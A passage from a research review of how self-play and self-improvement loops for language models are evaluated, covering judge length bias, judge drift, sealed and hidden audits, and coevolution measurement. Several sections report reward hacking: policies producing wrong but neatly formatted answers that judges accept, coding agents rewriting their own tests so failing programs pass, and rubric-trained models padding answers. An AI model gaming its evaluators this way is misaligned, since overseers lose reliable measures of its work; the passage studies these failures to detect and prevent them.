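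The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, comparing each model's answer with a baseline model's without knowing which was which. Three of them read each pair, and the majority decided. The later models beat the baseline by wider margins, as they had when GPT-4 was the judge.

However, the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. Their blind comparison can't rule this out, because people also tend to prefer longer answers. On tests with fixed answers, the third model was mostly no better than the first and sometimes worse. Accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent on school mathematics, and from 57.5 to 53.1 per cent on a set of hard science questions.

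### Taking length out of the win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how strongly answer length affects AlpacaEval scores. A model compared with itself should have a win rate of 50 per cent. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its ordinary answers was 64.3 per cent. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9 per cent.

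Their remedy is to estimate how much length sways the judge and then subtract that effect. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic(A + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + Bₓ)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. A is the general difference in quality between the model and its opponent, and Bₓ adjusts for the difficulty of prompt x. ΔL is how much longer the model's answer is, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. Because tanh flattens out, a tenth extra paragraph has less effect than the first. The length-controlled win rate is the average probability over all prompts with the length term set to zero.

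Suppose A and Bₓ add up to −0.5, φ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than its opponent's. The judge would prefer the answer 57 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent without the length term, so the model wins mainly because it writes more.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent as the instructions went from asking for concise answers to asking for detailed ones. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

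Correcting for length would probably shrink Yuan and colleagues' gain. Their models' opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, averages 2,049 characters per answer. Their first model's answers were much shorter than that, and their third model's were longer. If GPT-4's judgments in these comparisons were biased towards longer answers, removing that bias would raise the first model's win rate and lower the third's.

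A judge may also prefer headings or a confident tone, and that preference still affects the score unless someone measures it and adds another term to the regression. The regression can also remove deserved credit, since some long answers are better because they cover more. A model could exploit the correction by shortening its answers on prompts it handles badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by penalising large values of φ.

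### How J-Zero updates its three models

Chu and colleagues' J-Zero is a newer loop with the same basic design. Its Challenger and Solver start as copies of one Qwen3 base model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The judge is a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, already trained on preference data. The "zero data" in the paper's title therefore refers only to the loop, not to the training its models had beforehand.

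Each round has three stages. In the first, the Challenger trains for five steps while the Solver and the judge stay fixed. The Challenger writes tasks, the Solver answers each one several times, and the judge gives every answer a score between 0 and 1. The Challenger's reward for a task is one minus the average score, minus a penalty if the task resembles others in the batch. If the Solver averages 0.3 and the penalty is 0.1, the reward is 0.6.

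The Solver then trains for 15 steps on new tasks from the Challenger. The program keeps the tasks on which the judge's scores vary most, because the Solver learns nothing from a task on which every answer gets the same score. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their task and lowers the probability of the rest.

Finally, the judge trains for eight steps on pairs of answers. Its error on a pair is:

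−log σ(J(y⁺) − J(y⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function, and J(y⁺) and J(y⁻) are the judge's scores for the answer labelled better and the one labelled worse. The error shrinks as J(y⁺) − J(y⁻) grows. In half of the pairs, the Solver's answer is labelled better than the Challenger's, and in the other half, an answer assembled from three to five subtasks is labelled better than the Solver's single attempt.

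Chu and colleagues kept the judge's own verdicts out of these labels so that training would not reinforce its mistakes, but the labels still depend on the judge indirectly. The Solver was trained to score well with this judge, whereas the Challenger was not trained to answer tasks. If the judge overrates ornate prose, the Solver's answers will tend to be more ornate, and always labeling them as the winners will reinforce the judge's preference.

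Chu and colleagues checked the labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to pick the better answer in each pair, showing each pair in both orders and excluding ties. Claude preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 87.9 per cent of the time in the first round, but only about 66 per cent of the time later. They attribute the fall to harder tasks, on which both models write weak answers. Claude's preference for the assembled answers rose instead, from 21.1 per cent of the time in the first round to less than half in the next two and 70 to 80 per cent later.

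Because the judge trains on equal numbers of each kind, only about 55 per cent of its first-round labels matched Claude's choices, little better than chance. The figure was around 70 per cent by the later rounds. The judge probably learned little of use from the first few updates, even though its labels were independent of its own scores.

### Does changing the judge help?

The main test compares J-Zero with a version whose training judge never changes. Chu and colleagues also retrained two earlier loops that have no separate judge.

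*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses majority voting instead. The Solver answers each mathematics problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The program keeps only problems on which three to seven answers match the label. This standard can also drift, because the Solver's votes change as it trains. GPT-4o agreed with 79 per cent of the labels in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. The voting had not necessarily become worse, because the problems had also become harder. The first round's Solver, tested unchanged on all three sets of problems, scored 59 per cent on the first set and 47 per cent on the third.

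Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, rely on hints. One model writes a task and a hint, and a second answers the task both with and without the hint. The second model then learns to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint. The first model earns reward according to how far the hint changes the second model's probabilities for its original answer:

δ = average over words of [log p(word without hint) − log p(word with hint)]

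This avoids judge drift, but δ measures only how much the hint changes the model's expectations, so a misleading hint could also produce a large δ.

The table shows results for the smaller Qwen3 model. The checkable score covers eleven benchmarks in mathematics, general reasoning and following precise instructions. The open-ended score averages AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and a creative-writing test. The outside judges were Qwen3.6-27B for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard's hard prompts, and Gemma 4 31B for creative writing.

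| Training | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero, frozen training judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero, changing judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Most of the gain came without changing the judge. The version with a frozen judge gained 7.8 points on checkable tasks, compared with 9.5 for the full version, and 6.8 points on open-ended tasks, compared with 11.2. It kept pace with the full version for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full version improved through all ten.

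With a smaller, 3-billion-parameter judge, the advantage of a changing judge was only 0.6 points on checkable tasks and 2.8 on open-ended ones. With the larger judge and a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, the full method raised the open-ended score by just 0.35 points, from 16.97 to 17.32. Chu and colleagues report one score for each setup, so it is hard to know how much these differences would vary across training runs.

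### Two outside judges, two different results

The choice of outside judge can affect whether a self-play loop appears to work. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested R-Zero and G-Zero on Qwen3-8B-Base, using Qwen3-235B to judge AlpacaEval 2. Chu and colleagues later ran the same benchmark with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. Both groups report length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Policy | Judged by Qwen3-235B | Judged by Qwen3.6-27B |
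|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.94% | 12.93% |
| After R-Zero | 8.04% | 18.37% |
| After G-Zero | 8.47% | 18.39% |

Both loops slightly lowered the model's score under the first judge but raised it by more than five points under the second. The judge may not be the only cause of this difference, because each group trained its own versions of the policies. Scoring both groups' saved answers with both judges would show how much of the difference comes from the judge. Until someone does this, a win rate from one paper isn't a reliable baseline for another, even when both papers name the same benchmark.

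Qwen3.6-27B also belongs to the same family as the policies it scored, so it may rate their style too highly. A constant bonus for Qwen answers would cancel out, since every policy in the comparison started from the same model, but a bias toward traits that J-Zero's training happened to strengthen would not. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the checkable scores rose too. With Gemma as the judge, the 4-billion-parameter model's creative-writing score rose from 20.8 to 30.4. But the two judges scored different benchmarks, so it is unknown whether they would agree on the same answers.

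### When the test chooses the model

A judge that isn't used in training can still influence the result if developers use its scores to choose which model to report. Chu and colleagues stop training when the average score on either the checkable or the open-ended benchmarks begins to fall, and report the last version before the decline. They therefore use the same benchmarks to choose the model and to measure its success.

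Under this rule, every curve rises until its reported end, because the researchers cut it off at the first fall. The unbroken rise is therefore informative only for its length. If each average were equally likely to rise or fall in any round, independently of the other, the chance of both rising ten times in a row would be about one in a million, so luck alone could hardly produce J-Zero's ten rounds of improvement.

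The rule is more likely to stop slowly improving loops too early. Suppose each average has a 20 per cent chance of dipping by accident in any round, despite real progress. A run would then have only a 41 per cent chance of getting through two rounds without stopping. R-Zero and G-Zero both peaked after two rounds in Chu and colleagues' tests, which could partly reflect such dips. But R-Zero also declined in Huang and colleagues' own tests, where the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds and then fell to 46.5. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round.

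Selection can also inflate a score directly. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 29 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The best of ten equally good models would score about 2.4 points above its true win rate if their errors were independent, and less if the same prompts were easy for all of them. J-Zero's AlpacaEval 2 score for the smaller model rose by 22 points, from 6.2 to 28.6, so selection can explain only a small part of the gain. The changing judge's 1.7-point advantage on checkable tasks is less certain.

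A better arrangement is to choose the model on one set of prompts and report its score on another, as Yuan and colleagues did in 2024. They saved a version every 200 training steps and had Claude 2 compare each version's answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous version's. GPT-4 then scored the chosen models on separate prompts. Claude 2's preferences could still shape the model through the choice of version, but GPT-4's test scores played no part in that choice.

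### When a frozen judge runs out of room

A fixed judge may also be unable to recognise further improvement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) showed this with multiple-choice questions, using the most accurate model from each provider as a judge and treating its answers as the key. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underestimated the accuracy of better models.

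For example, suppose the judge knows the right answer to 80 of 100 questions. It marks the policy's answer correct whenever that answer matches its own, even if both are wrong. Suppose also that when the judge and the policy are both wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time, which is the average Kim and colleagues found on one set of questions.

| True accuracy of policy | Right on the judge's 80 | Right on the other 20 | Same wrong answer | Score from judge |
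|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55 | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| 90% | 76 | 14 | 3.6 | 79.6% |
| 100% | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

The improvement from 60 to 90 per cent appears about half its true size. The improvement from 90 to 100 almost disappears, because the judge marks the policy wrong on every question that only the policy gets right.

The limit is less strict for essays, since a reader can recognise better writing than they could produce. But if a judge can't distinguish a very good essay from a good one, its scores will level off while the policy is still improving. Developers can check for this by giving the judge human-ranked pairs of answers that are better than the policy's own. If it can't rank those pairs correctly, a flat score is weak evidence that the policy has stopped improving.

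Chu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the plateau with their frozen *training* judge. Over ten rounds, the accuracy of the judge that changed rose from 85.1 to 89.9 per cent on test pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style, and slipped from 97.4 to 96.7 per cent on pairs in which the better answer is also the more elaborate one. A judge that relies less on polish gives more useful feedback to a policy that already writes fluently.

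The result with the smaller judge fits this explanation less well. The policy reached 19.58 on open-ended tasks with a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge and 16.37 with a frozen 8-billion-parameter one. If the judge's ability set the limit, we would expect the policy to score lower with the smaller judge. The smaller model's judgments may have been closer to those of the outside judges, or the difference may be due to chance. The policy may also have learned to exploit the larger judge's errors, which audits with known answers can test.

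### What agreement between judges adds

Using several outside judges helps if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often they do. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

If φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is:

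n = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ̄)

With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, two judges are worth 1.44 and three are worth 1.68. Adding more judges would never bring the total above about 2.6.

The result was similar when the models chose the better of two answers, which is closer to what a self-play judge does. On this task the nine models were worth 1.99 votes, and the panel's majority was right 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent for its best member. But developers may not know in advance which member will be best.

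Choosing judges from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. In the sentence task, the average error correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models shared more errors, even after allowing for company and design. Developers who pick the strongest judges may therefore get ones that make many of the same mistakes.

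Other studies have also found that models share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

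Agreement among judges is still some evidence that they are right. The judges in Kohli's sentence task were wrong about 32 per cent of the time on average. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, partly because they agreed more often on easy items. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02 per cent of such items.

These figures concern single verdicts, whereas a self-play study averages hundreds of them. Averaging reduces random errors but not a bias shared by all the judges. If the judges agree on a gain, it is less likely to come from one judge's peculiarities. Disagreement is often more useful, because it shows that the gain depends on which judge is used.

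Developers can test a proposed panel on labelled examples before using it. Kohli advises caution if the panel is worth fewer than half as many votes as it has judges. Labels can also help correct the judges' scores. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no such correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 labelled answers without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge.

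## Audits against answers that can be checked

When answers can be checked, researchers can tell whether a policy has improved without a panel of judges. Zhou tests a judge-trained policy against an answer key hidden from both the policy and the judge, and calls this a *hidden-anchor audit*. The anchor here is the answer key, not a set of old answers that new judges rescore.

### Training on opinion with the key hidden

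Zhou used Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then accepted or rejected each answer without access to the answer key. Each DPO training pair had one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question. Zhou ran the loop with three random seeds and audited it on 1,319 separate questions.

Zhou deliberately made the policy reply in a fixed format that left little room for reasoning, so that the judge would have many wrong answers to assess. The policy got only about 20 per cent of the questions right, although the same model could solve 93 per cent of them when acting as judge.

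Self-play raised the judge's acceptance rate from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, while accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90 per cent and accuracy rose by 2.4 points, give or take 3.5. Those audits used only 128 questions, so they can't rule out a small real gain.

As a control, Zhou kept the training method and data the same but rewarded answers that matched the key. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge–truth gap barely changed, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's opinion and not from DPO itself. But even this perfect reward raised accuracy only slightly, so the policy had little to gain in this format under any judge. Its flat accuracy when trained on the judge's opinion therefore doesn't show that such training could never improve accuracy.

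### How large the gap can get

As before, let H and F be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and let x be the policy's accuracy. Subtracting x from the acceptance rate, xH + (1 − x)F, gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − x)F − x(1 − H)

The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the correct answers it rejects. Since F can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative, the gap can't exceed 1 − x.

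Before self-play, x was 0.209, H was 0.964 and F was 0.651:

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507

After self-play, the average gap over the three runs was 0.735, close to the ceiling of about 0.80. More than two-thirds of that gap existed before training, because the judge was already lenient. Self-play added about 0.23. In the run for which Zhou gives detailed rates, F rose to 0.906 while H stayed at about 0.96, so nearly all of the increase came from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

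The ceiling is much lower when the policy is usually right. The table uses accuracy before self-play to calculate it, as Zhou does.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, little reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8B, mathematics, little reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
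| 4B, mathematics, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

When the policy could reason at length, the gap shrank to 8.6 points, mainly because the policy gave few wrong answers. The judge still accepted more than half of those. The gap could grow in a loop that keeps generating harder tasks, as J-Zero does, because the policy would give more wrong answers for the judge to accept.

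### A frozen judge reports the false gain too

Self-play also raised the share of wrong answers that a frozen copy of the original judge accepted. On 128 questions, the share rose from 65 to 89 per cent for the 4B model, from 44 to 93 per cent for the 8B model and from 60 to 89 per cent for the 14B model. The new errors were neatly laid out and shorter on average than the old ones, but the arithmetic was wrong.

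We can estimate how much the 4B policy would have appeared to improve under the frozen judge. The policy's accuracy on these questions was about 30 per cent. If the frozen judge accepted 96 per cent of the correct answers throughout, its overall acceptance rate would have risen from about 75 to 91 per cent. The loop's final acceptance rate was also 91 per cent, so referee drift explains almost none of the apparent gain. Scoring every round with the frozen judge would therefore have left nearly all of the false gain, because that gain came from exploitation.

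The same thing can happen without training. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one that its own judge rated highest. Hidden tests checked whether each program worked. With one program per problem, the judge–truth gap was 20 points. With 16 to choose from, it was 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. Neither the policy nor the judge had changed, so the gap grew only because choosing from more programs favoured those that the judge overrated.

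Exploitation does not occur in every run. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no real change in accuracy. It did not rise in the other two. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a loop is safe.

### What other judges would have reported

Zhou then gave the 4B policy's wrong answers to judges that had not been used in training. The table comes from the run with the least inflation.

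| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the loop's own | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after self-play, although only one of them was used to train the policy. The three judges in the last row agreed on 55 per cent of the later wrong answers, whereas they would have agreed on about 47 per cent if their errors had been independent.

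An outside judge would still have been less misleading. With these rates, the formula for acceptance gives a rise from 72 to 92 per cent for the loop's own judge, from 81 to 93 for Gemma, and from 54 to 58 for Llama. All three gains are false, but Llama's is about a quarter the size of the loop's, partly because Llama also began to reject more correct answers.

That advantage can disappear if the outside judges are used in training. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. A Qwen3-14B judge kept out of the reward accepted 85 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 56, and accuracy did not improve. Training against the panel had produced wrong answers that judges in general were more likely to accept.

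### Making the judge answer first

A judge told to recompute each answer, and to reject it when uncertain, still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. When Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which remained in view, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2 per cent. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about equally well.

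A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7 per cent here. With the first prompt, the false-positive rate was still ten times higher, so seeing the policy's answer must have influenced the judge's working.

This remedy needs a judge that can do the task. On the coding problems with 16 programs each, the 8B judge's gap fell from 38 to 23 points when it wrote its own solution first. The 1.7B judge's gap rose from 59 to 64, because most of its solutions were wrong. Zhou also used the independent judge to supply the training reward for the mathematics policy. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

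Another option is to give the judge a few correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on a judge's scores improved at first, but much later in training its accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the judge the correct answers for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse. An audit then needs a separate set of answers that were not given to the judge.

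### A sealed judge beside the loop's own

Zhou's main runs were too short to show how a judge's errors develop over many rounds. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang and colleagues followed robot and driving policies for five to eight rounds. Two judges scored each new policy. The first was part of the training loop and was retrained every round. The second was a *sealed judge*, whose test conditions and scores were hidden from the training process.

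The robot loop taught a simulated arm to put groceries in a basket. A classifier labelled each attempt a success or a failure based on its final camera images. The policy then trained on the attempts labelled as successes, and the classifier retrained on its own labels. The sealed judge used the simulator's record of where the object ended up.

The classifier accepted an average of 5 per cent of the policy's failures in the first round. This false-positive rate rose unevenly to a peak of 32 per cent in the sixth. In five of the nine runs led by the classifier, it clearly overstated the gain in at least one early round.

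Exploitation and drift both contributed to the classifier's errors. In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures, including attempts that ended with the gripper still holding a can at the edge of the basket. A copy frozen before the loop began gave two of these failures higher scores, so retraining had not caused the mistake. Referee drift occurred in another run, where the policy's training attempts happened to include no failures. After retraining on those attempts, the classifier accepted all 36 of the next policy's failures, while the frozen copy accepted none. Over 114 rounds, freezing the classifier would have changed seven decisions, but no run would have kept a different policy.

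In the driving loop, a learned critic scored 20 possible paths for each camera frame and chose one for the policy to imitate. The frames came from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The sealed judge measured driving quality in Boston on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic retrained on true scores in some runs and on its own preferences in others.

After the first round, the critic trained on its own preferences overstated the gain by 0.095, of which 0.070 was judge error and the rest was a transfer gap. The critic trained on true scores overstated it by 0.045. The critic trained on its own preferences kept one new policy in each of its three runs, and all three drove worse in Boston than the policies they replaced.

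Later the critics became too pessimistic. Across all 45 candidates in the main runs, judge error averaged −0.05 and the transfer gap averaged +0.04. These nearly cancelled, so the average difference between reported and outside gains was misleadingly small.

Huang and colleagues also started three control runs from a stronger, publicly released policy. Its successors improved by about 0.05 on the loop's own test frames but lost between 0.075 and 0.107 in Boston. About 70 per cent of that drop already appeared on unfamiliar recordings from the training cities, so the policies had mostly adapted to particular recordings rather than to cities. In these runs, even a judge with no error on the loop's own frames would have approved worse policies, keeping 8 of the 15 candidates. The same judge would have kept none of the 45 candidates in the main runs.

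### Deciding which policies to keep

A sealed judge can also decide whether each new policy replaces the old one. Huang and colleagues fix the test conditions before training begins, then run both policies under the same conditions. A betting test, like those used earlier to detect drift, continues until it shows the new policy is better or worse, or until the budget runs out. The loop keeps the new policy only if the test shows it is better. In theory, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 5 per cent per decision.

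The test was checked on 76 pairs of driving policies whose true difference was known from the full Boston set. It accepted 11 of 12 real gains, none of 59 losses and none of five differences close to zero. This shows that the test can give the right result for Boston from part of the data, but a policy that passes could still do worse in another city.

Sealed decisions were also useful in a loop that produced real gains. Huang and colleagues started with a weak driving policy and trained it each round to imitate human drivers on new frames. The sealed test accepted all 11 candidates that improved directly on the starting policy, while the critic accepted one. The policies started at 0.638 and ended at 0.674 under the sealed test and 0.649 under the critic.

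However, a conventional test using true scores on the loop's own frames did better, at 0.689. The gains in this loop did carry over to Boston, but the sealed test discarded many of the smaller ones because its results on them were inconclusive. A strict test protects a loop from bad updates, but it also slows a loop that mostly produces good ones. The advantage was also modest in the robot loop. On familiar starting positions, runs led by the sealed judge improved by 18 percentage points, compared with 21 for runs led by the classifier. On new starting positions, the sealed runs improved by 6 points and the classifier runs by 2.

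### When an agent writes its own tests

Coding agents can change their judge more directly, by rewriting the tests their programs must pass. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to write programs that play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model revised both its program and its tests. The researchers then evaluated the final program in hidden games with altered conditions, such as controls that sometimes repeated the previous action.

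All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-assigned score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but in 15 of them the program played worse than random play. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on their own tests in all five games, yet in the hidden games they scored zero in Seaquest and −21, the minimum, in Pong.

Some models never found a good strategy, while others found one and later overwrote it. In one series of Breakout programs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout, so the tests did not reveal either decline.

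Stricter rules for the tests did not fix this. Guo and colleagues tried two rules separately. One allowed only changes that made the tests harder, but an agent can make its tests harder without making them more like the real game. The other required each program to beat a trivial opponent. On Breakout, each rule gave worse final programs than no rule for four of the six models tested.

Guo and colleagues therefore added a hidden audit that compares each new program with the current one. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted the program. If the new program is clearly worse, the old program and its tests stay. On Breakout, the audit raised the final score for all six models, including from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. In 12 comparisons on other games, it raised nine scores, left two unchanged and lowered one.

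Much of this benefit may come from being able to return to an earlier version. When every method got the same number of attempts, the average Breakout score was 7.7 with no protection, 15.4 with the hidden audit, and 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep the old version. By these figures, about four-fifths of the improvement did not require an outside test. The comparison covers only four models, and the hidden audit had a much bigger lead in the larger experiment, where the number of attempts was not equal.

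Keeping the audit's scores secret seems to matter too. When Guo and colleagues revealed the scores to the agents, the final programs were worse for five of the six models and equally good for the sixth. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7, but its results varied so much between runs that the size of the effect is uncertain.

The audit can also be wrong. In one run it accepted a program because the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, but the score in the final hidden games fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected the next 19 candidates, so the loop never recovered the better program.

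Guo and colleagues' rule is more permissive than the one in *Keep or Roll Back?*, because it accepts any program that isn't clearly worse than the current one. This lets an agent make changes that help only later, but small losses can build up. If the rule tolerated a 5 per cent drop each time, ten such drops would cut the score by 40 per cent without any being rejected. Comparing each candidate with the best earlier version as well as the current one would catch the cumulative loss.

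### How far the results carry over to essays and advice

The basic failure also occurs outside mathematics, code and robotics. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images and revised their answers over five turns, using their own checks as feedback. Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 per cent. Among the answers that began wrong, the models' checks falsely accepted 87.7 per cent at least once.

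Those questions had correct answers, but open-ended medical advice has no answer key, so researchers have to check it with a stronger panel of judges or a separate set of criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to satisfy rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini awarding the points. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the points the model newly gained at each stage. In medicine, the share of these points that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. GPT-4o-mini was fixed throughout, so the rise resembles Zhou's result with a frozen judge.

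Training with a stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. When the three panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, so the policy could earn points by adding material. An outside judge that applies the loop's own rubric can miss this kind of failure.

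The type of writing also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained separate models with rubrics in four fields. In medicine, the rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. On a similar measure of whether answers were appropriate, scores fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in creative and other writing.

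This suggests that advice is more exposed than essays, at least with rubrics like these. Advice often depends on one decision, such as whether to call an ambulance, and extra material can hide it. The same material may not do an essay much harm. But language models assigned all of these scores, and their verdicts can differ widely. When two judges compared the science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model 1 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. The apparent gain in writing could also be judge-relative.

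A growing disagreement between judges is informative even without an answer key. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias in either judge can't make the training judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's scores fall. A bias toward or against something that training changes could still have that effect. For example, the stronger judge's scores could fall because it unfairly marks down long answers and the policy has begun to write longer ones.

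Judges that change during an open-ended loop can also do well. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a system that revises its drafts and updates its judge without retraining the model that writes the drafts. On one benchmark, an updated judge accepted 94 revisions, of which an outside evaluator rated 73 better, seven worse and 14 tied. That is a much better record than Zhou's judge had on mathematics, but it depends on another evaluator's preferences and leaves out any good revisions that the judge rejected.

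Having the judge answer first is hard to adapt to essays. Two excellent essays on the same question may have little in common, so a judge that accepted only essays similar to its own would reject good work. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric before it reads the answer, but has not tested this. Developers can already audit the parts of an essay that have right answers. They could ask the policy for an essay based on a set of documents, then count the invented quotations and wrong dates in each round. If the judge's scores rise while these errors become more common, the policy is getting worse in at least one respect that readers care about. A falling error count would be encouraging, but it would not show that the essays had become more insightful or better written.

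## Fixed pools of opponents and baseline answers

Without an answer key, developers can compare a policy's answers with other answers and count the wins. The win rate depends on the opponent as well as the policy, and in self-play the opponent is often an earlier version of the same policy. Researchers studying coevolution, in which two populations evolve by competing with each other, ran into this problem in the 1990s.

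*Tracking the Red Queen* (Cliff and Miller, 1995) describes the difficulty of measuring progress against opponents that also change. Suppose simulated predators catch their prey in half of all chases. If both sides become faster, the predators may still catch half, so their measured fitness stays flat although they have improved. If the prey get worse at dodging, the predators' measured fitness rises although they have learned nothing. To address this, Cliff and Miller tested each generation's best individual against opponents from earlier generations, which no longer change.

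A later method, the master tournament, adds matches against future opponents, so that every generation of one population meets every generation of the other. The results form a square much like the judge-by-policy grid, and ordinary evolution produces only the results on its diagonal.

Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, used such a square to study simulated creatures that compete for a cube. They ran two populations for 500 generations and played 50 champions from each against the 50 from the other. In one run, an early champion could beat all 50 opponents, including those that had not yet evolved. Selection discarded it because a rival from its own population scored slightly better against the current opponent. The other population soon evolved a strategy that beat the rival, but the discarded champion would have beaten that strategy too.

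### Beating one's ancestors and being better overall

In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon distinguish three kinds of progress: *local progress* is doing better against current opponents, *historical progress* is doing better against the opponents one's ancestors faced, and *global progress* is doing better against all possible opponents. Matches against ancestors measure historical progress, but developers usually want global progress.

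A creature's record in its own run can be a poor guide to how it does against other opponents. Miconi and Channon tested champions against 150 opponents from three populations, including those of a separate run. Two champions that were unbeaten in their own run won nearly every match, but other unbeaten champions did much worse. One population that had produced several unbeaten champions was weaker than a population from the other run that had produced none.

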